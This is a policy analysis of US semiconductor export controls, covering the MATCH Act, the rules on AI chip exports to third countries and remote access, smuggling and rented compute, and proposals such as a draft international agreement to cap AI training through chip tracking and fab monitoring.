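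China may not keep buying chipmaking machines at the pace of 2024 and 2025. Zhang reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect higher sales elsewhere, so it doesn't show how many fewer machines China is buying.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. It would ban sales of all immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China except existing foreign-owned fabs. It would also place tighter limits on SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and their affiliates. A committee removed a broader ban on some etching tools from the bill.

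The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign-made machines, even those with only a trace of controlled American content. According to Zhang, the Senate version would first require a finding that diplomatic efforts have been exhausted and that further delay would materially harm American security.

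Legally this repeats the American pipeline sanctions of 1982, which European governments told their firms to ignore. ASML would find it harder to ignore American rules, because its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its machines. The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, as its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing on 25 November. The deadline gives Chinese firms a reason to rush to buy again. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, China could import about 60 more immersion machines in the 240 days that the House draft allows.

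The record since 2022 gives supporters of a complete sales ban a strong argument. The same immersion machine can print a 28 nm chip for a car or a layer of a 7 nm AI processor, so a technical limit on the machine cannot separate the two uses. Rules that depend on the buyer have been only partly effective, because unlisted firms bought the machines instead. Brown adds that lithography is the tool China will take longest to replace, and that a gradual, lasting restriction is less likely than a sudden one to provoke another cut-off of rare earths. The last point is less reassuring now, because China threatened countermeasures against new American chip rules in November and its pauses on mineral controls run out in January.

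Opponents answer that the ban would affect far more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and could not expand that output without new machines. Older kinds of memory, whose prices are already high, would become scarcer. Toolmakers would lose money they spend on research. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. These costs would make the ban expensive, but they would fall mostly on ordinary buyers and the toolmakers, so they aren't evidence that it would fail.

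### Servicing

The sharpest disagreement is over servicing the machines already in China. American toolmakers may not service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The April bill would have closed that gap by denying all licences to service tools at the named companies. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and would gradually lose capacity without it. Bernstein's analysts thought the bill could freeze China's advanced capacity at present levels and make its machines almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

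In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography specialist, makes the best case against this. If ASML had to abandon some 350 machines, they would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data, according to Hindustan Times's summary. ASML has its own reason to agree, since it wants to keep sensitive information out of Chinese hands, as Tom's Hardware reports in *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*.

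Both effects are likely. Output would fall first, as parts ran short. Over several years, Chinese engineers would learn from doing the servicing themselves, and the EUV prototype shows that they can already reuse salvaged parts. A servicing ban would therefore lower output for a few years but help the Chinese industry that the controls most need to hold back. It makes sense only if those few years are unusually important, for instance because AI is about to become much more powerful. Brown argues that the United States needs time for that reason.

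By 4 December, House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to put a compromise version of the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The compromise would require foreign firms to get American permission to service restricted machines, while the earlier text would have banned the work. The final text was not yet public and both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

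Licensing lets officials keep allowing ASML's engineers into fabs that make ordinary chips while barring them from SMIC's advanced lines. Officials can also change these decisions later, and the Act's sponsors wrote it largely to take that discretion away from an administration that had reversed itself on the H20 and then allowed the H200. Much of the Act's effect on machines already in China would depend on who grants the licences.

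The House draft would also have expired after five years. If the final text keeps that clause and becomes law this month, the ban on new machines will end in December 2031, shortly before the earliest date AI Futures Project gives for a Chinese-made machine that can print 7 nm chips in volume. To keep the ban, Congress would have to renew it just as Chinese fabs were deciding whether to rely on their own toolmakers or return to ASML.

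## Controls on countries that import their AI chips, 2023 to 2026

Most countries that run AI processors cannot make them. Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states have data centres full of foreign chips, but none has a fab that could produce replacements. Malaysia packages chips for foreign companies, and Singapore makes older kinds. American licensing decisions therefore constrain these countries more than they constrain China. In return for chips, they can offer land, electricity and, in the Gulf, a great deal of money.

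American officials have sought to limit sales to these countries to keep the largest AI systems in the United States and allied countries, and because they feared that chips sold elsewhere would end up serving China. Buyers in Malaysia can send chips on to China, much as petrol reached Rhodesia through South Africa. Unlike petrol, chips can also serve Chinese customers over the internet without leaving Malaysia.

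### The licences of 2023

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes American export controls, extended its licence requirement for AI chips beyond China. From 17 November exporters needed a licence to ship them to about 45 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS said it would normally approve these licences, except for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Exporters also needed a licence to sell to any company with its headquarters or parent company in an embargoed country, wherever that company operated.

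Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the list. All four then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of this demand came from data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies. These companies could not buy the best chips, but the rules apparently let them rent the chips abroad. The rule covered chips "for" a Chinese company but did not say whether that included chips it only rented. BIS had also advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user.

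### The Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could buy almost freely. Embargoed countries could expect refusals. All other countries, including Singapore, Brazil, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, were in a middle tier, with a cap on the chips each could buy.

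BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Each middle-tier country could import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Elon Musk's company xAI had twice that many in one data centre in Memphis by late 2024.

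Countries could get chips beyond the cap in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward it, and a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. An approved company could install as many as 320,000 H100 equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could get a general approval if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

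The rule also required some buyers in allied countries to promise not to pass on chips, or rent out access to them, outside the allied group, according to JD Supra. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the deadline for exporters to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, it did so because the paperwork would have burdened American companies and the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Greek delegation of 1925 had made a similar complaint about tutelage, but the importers of 2025 had the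 support of Nvidia and other large American sellers.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that nobody knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year of uncertainty, and that BIS's guidance let data centres keep using and servicing them.

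### The Gulf deals

The Gulf states negotiated their own terms. In 2024 G42, the main AI company in the UAE, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and the UAE agreed a framework under which the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Most were to go to data centres run by American companies. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE about a tenth of that annual number over three years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips each.

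In July 2026 BIS let the Emirati government and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence. It cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would match its own data centre investments with investments in American ones.

The UAE's chip industry is no larger than Malaysia's, and American officials had long worried about the UAE's ties to China. It got better terms because it had something to offer in return. A cap negotiated this way reflects the importer's bargaining power as well as the risk of diversion, so other countries may not learn much from it about how to earn the same treatment.

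### Smuggled chips and rented chips

No one can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates depend heavily on the method. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used press reports and other indirect evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached Chinese buyers in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. That figure covers only deals its reporters could trace.

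Trade statistics do not reliably show where chips are delivered. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to Singapore, but only because many customers had their invoices sent there. Deliveries to Singapore made up less than 2% of its sales.

Prosecutors have pursued only part of the trade. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving about $390 million of servers that had gone on to Malaysia. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they exported or tried to export. Together, the cases cover about half the value that the Financial Times traced in a single quarter.

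BIS can also fine companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking tools worth $126 million to a listed Chinese company through South Korea. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. Bosch, which reported its own $72 million in sales to Huawei, paid $36 million. Fines like these probably deter large manufacturers, which have a business to protect, more than they deter small brokers.

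The largest open inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, including to Chinese customers. The company is suspected of diverting chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Megaspeed has denied breaking American export rules, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its own checks had found no diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism because his department has not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, according to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026).

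Moving chips to China without a licence was clearly illegal throughout, but renting them to Chinese companies from Malaysia seemed legal to most of the industry. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which are barred from China. Singh reports the claim without giving DePue's evidence. Even if it is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad, so it would not show that the chips were smuggled.

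Renting is probably the larger channel now. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expects rented chips to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's report, which relays Nikkei Asia, gives no method for this forecast. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese companies rent nearly a million H100 equivalents abroad. If that is a quarter of China's total, the total is almost four million. Chinese-designed chips account for only about a million, which would leave almost two million H100 equivalents of foreign chips in China. That seems more than legal sales and smuggling could have supplied, so ChinaTalk's figure may be too high or the institute's share too low.

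### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a 132-page rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) quotes the agency as aiming to stop buyers from getting around existing limits through data centres in third countries. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

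The rule's main new control requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. Several sites count as one data centre if they pool their work. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, or roughly 300 Blackwell chips, which fit in just over four racks. The Diffusion Rule let a buyer order more than twice as much without a licence.

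Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describe several features that reach beyond the original sale:

- If an operator starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold after it has installed the chips, it needs a licence for the change of use.
- The limit also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.
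- An exporter has to find out who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the operator won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.
- Data centres already renting large amounts to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

A data centre is exempt if the exporter reports it and it only runs "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software.

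The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). American operators are not exempt from the limit on renting to Chinese companies.

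| Buyer | From November 2023 | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | licence, normally approved | capped at about 50,000 H100s over three years | no licence for the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | licence, normally approved | same cap | licence, normally approved |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | no licence | same cap | licence, unless the buyer is American |
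| Chinese companies outside China | licence, normally refused | licence, normally refused | the same, and a limit on renting |

The threshold of 750 chips still allows useful work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which are as fast as H100s at raw calculation. On 750 chips that would take about five months. The largest models of 2026 need far more computing. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres and use them to run finished models for customers, though it could not combine them for one big training run.

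The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control renting. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power, and that companies in breach should report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* criticises this as making the ban retroactive. Companies had good reason to read the old rule differently, given what BIS had told them about selling computing power.

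Foreign data centres have a stronger reason to comply than the European turbine makers had in 1982, because they will need newer chips within a few years and American companies design nearly all the chips they want.

### Which supplies a government can still cut off

How much leverage a supplier keeps depends on how the other state gets its computing power.

| Source of computing power | When a supplier can cut it off | What the target keeps |
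|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | at any time | models it has already trained |
| Imported chips | before shipment | the chips, for several years |
| Chips made at home | hardly at all | its factories and their output |

A supplier can cut off rented computing power at once, like gas from a pipeline, because the user holds no stock. Imported chips keep working after sales stop, as China's Dutch lithography machines do, but their owner gradually falls behind as newer chips come out. For example, a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100 from two years earlier. A state that makes its own chips, as China does in limited quantities, can lose only foreign tools, parts and materials.

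A government can cut off rented computing power at any time, but only if the operator obeys. The United States can order an American cloud company to cut off a customer, whereas a Malaysian company will turn away a paying customer only if it fears fines or losing future chips. This helps to explain why Washington exempts American buyers from the licence requirements for the five countries and wanted American companies to run most of the Emirati data centres.

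On this ranking, there is a case for letting Chinese companies rent chips. Washington could cut off their access to chips rented in Malaysia in a crisis, and renting gives them less reason to buy Huawei's. The new rule uses that leverage now. But the leverage would be worth little in a crisis if Chinese companies had already finished training, because they could copy the trained models home. The effect on Huawei should also be small for now, since yields and memory limit its output more than demand does.

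A better objection is that China can make up some of the loss itself. If it let in the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong, they would replace more than half of the about one million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

### Checking where the chips are

Officials who license a chip for Malaysia need some way to know that it stays there. In 2025 BIS reportedly had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia, so they could not rely on visits. The best-known alternative is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

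distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 km away, consistent with a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has copied its key. False alarms are therefore more likely than missed diversions, and an inspector can follow up a chip that answers late or not at all.

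The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into controlled AI chips within six months of the act becoming law and to report signs of diversion. That summer, Nvidia objected to building hidden controls into chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had such features. A check that only reports a chip's location is much less intrusive than a remote off switch, and Nvidia has since developed optional software that can estimate where its chips are. But buyers who distrust Washington may not believe that the check does nothing else, and they could buy from Huawei instead.

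Location checks would help against smuggling but not against renting, because a rented chip is where its licence requires it to be. To monitor renting, BIS relies on the data centres' own customer records. Electricity use offers a rough independent check. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a company that claims to run 100,000 of them should use about 140 megawatts. If it uses 40 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. But 750 rented H100s draw only about one megawatt, too little to stand out in a large data centre's electricity bill.

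### How importers have responded

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new American rule gives other governments a reason to do the same, because the Commerce Department says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Merchants' associations in neutral countries accepted similar duties in 1915 to keep their access to British goods.

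Importing countries have found it harder to turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, just after BIS warned companies of the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on them. The government withdrew the announcement within days. Huawei also has few chips to export while Chinese companies cannot get enough of them. If Chinese output grows, Huawei could export more, and importers that have faced American caps and licences would have a reason to buy.

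A few importers are trying to build chip industries of their own. Malaysia agreed in March 2025 to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. A country can develop chip designers much faster than fabs, but its designers still need TSMC or Samsung to make their chips. The November rule requires fabs and packaging companies to get a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Only companies with headquarters in Taiwan or two groups of favoured countries can qualify as authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which has a large chip design industry and is a close American ally. Malaysian and Brazilian designers appear to face the same obstacle. BIS moved the UAE into one of the favoured groups in July, so Emirati designers may be able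 to qualify.

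## Proposals to enforce limits on AI through the chip supply

The United States uses chip controls to keep China behind in AI. Since 2025 some researchers have proposed using the same chokepoints to hold every country, including the United States, below an agreed level of AI development. This is harder because a government that wants a lead can accept a rival making 1–2% as many AI chips, while an international limit fails if any state has enough chips to exceed it, even if the leader has a hundred times more.

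### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until it can be made safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would run the monitoring.

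Training an AI model takes a very large number of operations, and the draft would limit that number. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat fewer than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To enforce these limits, members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored building.

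The authors chose 16 because so few chips would take very long to break the ban. The chips work twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the authors assume that they run at half speed, so the H100's 16-bit rate still applies:

- 16 chips × 989 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second
- 10²² operations ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10²⁴ operations take a hundred times as long, or two years

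Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Companies could keep larger clusters and continue running existing models on them under supervision.

The main rules on chips are:

- **Existing chips.** Within 120 days, members find every cluster above the threshold and enter it in a register, which they update every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify that someone has destroyed it.
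- **New chips.** Monitors follow each AI chip from the fab through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre, and they watch HBM production too. A plant they cannot track has to stop making AI chips, and the council may cap total output.
- **Trade between members.** Members can normally buy AI chips from each other. Buying chipmaking machines takes the council's unanimous consent, and the council considers whether the buyer might later leave the agreement.
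- **Trade with other states.** Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside. Those states also need permission to buy ordinary chips made at 28 nm or finer.

Under the draft, a state outside the agreement could still rent computing power from chips in member countries, where monitors would check how it used them. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on renting only as a further step, if members needed one.

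### Tracking, refusing and halting

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals to enforce limits on AI through the chip supply, and considers whether each type of enforcement would still work if dangerous models came to need less computing power.

Proposed controls on new chips include three measures. Chip tracking follows each chip from the fab to a monitored building. Transfer controls prohibit sales outside the agreement. Fab controls halt production at plants that monitors cannot track and prohibit sales of chipmaking machines to outsiders. Tracking and transfer controls keep working as restricted AI development requires less computing power, because monitors follow every chip individually, although a thief would need to steal fewer chips. Fab controls become less effective because a small, crude fab could eventually make enough chips for that development.

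Six of the eight proposals would track chip production, but only two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Only Scher and colleagues consider limiting cloud access for non-members.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the three measures would be enough today, since in the worst case governments could halt production at the few plants that matter. They say they assess only technical feasibility, not sovereignty or the response to violations. Those omissions are important because a leading fab is easy to find, but nobody can close it without its government's consent or the use of force.

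### Keeping chipmaking in few places

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues that governments should keep the chip industry concentrated even if they have not decided to limit AI. Monitors can cover a few chip factories, toolmakers and makers of high-bandwidth memory, but they would struggle if chipmaking spread to many countries. Tracking new chips is also much easier than finding chips already sold. Barnett therefore wants governments to let chipmaking machines go only to countries likely to accept inspections later. He would also steer small buyers towards renting computing power, which keeps the chips in large data centres.

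He argues for restricting machines now, while it costs relatively little, so that governments can still control the supply later. A government that waited for proof of danger might find chips and fabs spread too widely to control. He lists the loss of control over new production as difficult to reverse.

Export controls can help to create a second supply chain, and they have already pushed Chinese fabs towards Chinese tools. A second supply chain would hurt an American policy of staying ahead more than it would hurt a joint agreement, because if China were a founding member, monitors could watch its fabs as well as Taiwan's. The agreement depends on how many states have fabs and whether those states join, so a second supply chain inside it would be less of a problem than a small one outside it.

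These proposals come from a small group of people. Barnett helped to write the draft agreement, and Koopmanschap helped to write one of the other seven proposals in his comparison. The weaknesses they admit are therefore stronger evidence than their judgement that the measures would suffice.

### Three states

A state with no chip factories might refuse to join an agreement limiting AI when it already owns 50,000 H100s, about as many as the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country. Members could immediately stop selling it AI chips. They could also withhold the ordinary chips it needs for phones, cars and machinery, which would put it under far more pressure than losing AI chips alone.

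But the 50,000 chips keep working for several years. On the draft's assumptions, they could pass 10²⁴ operations in about six hours. Two of the other proposals set the ban at 10²⁷, which the same chips would take about eight months to reach, giving other governments time to notice and respond. The cut-off stops this state from adding chips, but in the early years the agreement would depend on sanctions and threats.

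A state that refuses limits is harder to constrain if it has its own fabs, though a fab alone does not make it independent. South Korea makes processors and HBM but relies on Dutch lithography machines and American design software. If members withheld parts and servicing, its output would fall. China is much closer to independence. ChinaTalk estimates that its stock of Chinese-designed chips is equivalent to about a million H100s. If those chips worked as one cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in under two weeks. Inspectors could not track new chips there, and an order to halt untracked fabs would have no effect.

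The draft then allows what it calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Fabs would be as exposed to bombing as Germany's synthetic fuel plants were. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but those attacks led to the loss of most inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments would act anyway, and that written rules can restrain them. Under the draft, force is a last resort, and a state that uses it must say publicly what would make it stop.

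Scher and colleagues worry in particular about a state that joins the agreement, builds fabs and then withdraws. While the state is a member, the council can refuse it chipmaking machines or cap its output. A member must give 12 months' notice to leave, and during that year it must hand over its monitored chips and chipmaking machines or disable them under supervision. The heaviest obligations therefore come when a government is least willing to cooperate. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a weapon despite the consequences. If a departing state refused to comply, the coalition would still know where its fabs and chips were, and it could withhold spare parts.

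| Measure | No fabs, refuses | Has fabs, refuses | Joins, builds fabs, withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing AI chips | stops growth | little effect if its own chips are good enough | little effect once its fabs work |
| Refusing machines, parts and servicing | prevents it from building fabs | slows its fabs, more so if they rely on foreign tools | works best before the fabs exist |
| Tracking chips from the fab | covers members' exports | does not reach home production | works until inspectors leave |
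| Limiting rented chips | works if members adopt the optional ban | little effect | little effect |
| Halting untracked fabs | not needed | only by force | by order while a member, then only by force |
| What the state keeps | chips it already owns | chips and home output | chips and fabs, unless it hands them over |

Scher and colleagues list stronger barriers to withdrawal but leave them out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, or members could put important data centres in third countries. Refusing to supply chipmaking machines is the measure most likely to work against a state that has not yet built fabs, since it does not depend on switches or on the state's later cooperation.

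### Chips that already exist

Millions of AI chips would already be in use when any limit took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

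Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which draw as much power as a town and hold most of the chips. The third column below gives their timetable. The last column combines their figures with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what an outsider could see.

| Cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When monitors would have it registered | How visible it is |
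|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 | very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | day 1 | cooling equipment usually shows on satellite images |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 4 months | day 100 | fits in a shipping container |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | two servers |

The two-year timetable conflicts with the draft's own text, which gives members 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold. Two years seems more realistic. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could be used to break the ban in less than two weeks, and satellites would probably miss it.

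Detection would be much easier if the ban began at 10²⁷ operations, because 10,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to reach that limit. But the ban would then permit models trained with a thousand times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, as Chinese fabs did with lithography machines. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to locate chips before the agreement takes effect and then compare declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Members would also offer whistleblowers asylum. Smuggled chips would escape many of these checks, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

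### When training needs fewer chips

Better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. The draft's two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. At the slower rate, training that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² after a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could do that much in a week. At the faster rate, the same reduction would take about 13 months.

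Members could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to find smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of those to fail first. Scher and colleagues therefore propose to ban research that makes training more efficient, along with research into better AI chips and ways of making them. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them and track where they work.

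This reply fails if AI systems can do the research themselves. Barnett says that companies are racing to automate AI research, and that controls on human researchers would be much less effective if the companies succeed. Running a dangerous model would also be far easier than training it, and might take only a few chips. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Chip controls can therefore delay the training of a dangerous model but do little to contain one that already exists. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously pose this problem, but that judgement is now more than a year old and the field changes quickly.

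### Secret fabs and diverted wafers

Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. Such a fab would become possible if the computing power needed fell far enough, but they expect hidden data centres to evade inspectors sooner, since a fab would still be larger and easier to detect than a data centre. Barnett thinks a way to make chips without huge factories is unlikely to emerge in the near term, because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

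An ordinary fab that secretly makes some AI chips seems a more likely problem. Making 10,000 dies would take about 420 wafers at the yield assumed earlier for Chinese processors, 24 good dies per wafer. One immersion machine could print these in under three days, even with the extra steps that DUV needs. A fab making car or phone chips could hide that much work more easily than a government could hide a new factory. But the processors would still need HBM and advanced packaging, which is a good reason to monitor those too.

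### Military sites and monitoring hardware

The draft covers military data centres but lets them have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks. The council would also have to agree unanimously to any surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to make up for this. Barnett acknowledges that governments may refuse to include military chips in tracking, but he points to the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust.

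Lighter inspection of military sites depends on automated checks that are mostly unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by how close they were to use.

| State of development | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, export controls |
| Mainly needs engineering | location checks by reply time, chip registers |
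| Needs research | counting a chip's calculations securely, proving how someone trained a model, off-switches on chips |
| Speculative | requiring several governments to approve a training run electronically |

Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals, but only where the data centre cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. The H100 has counters that record its calculations, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Current AI chips also have a protected mode that can prove to an outsider what software is running, but Ansari also reports that it works on only one chip at a time, while the largest training runs use thousands.

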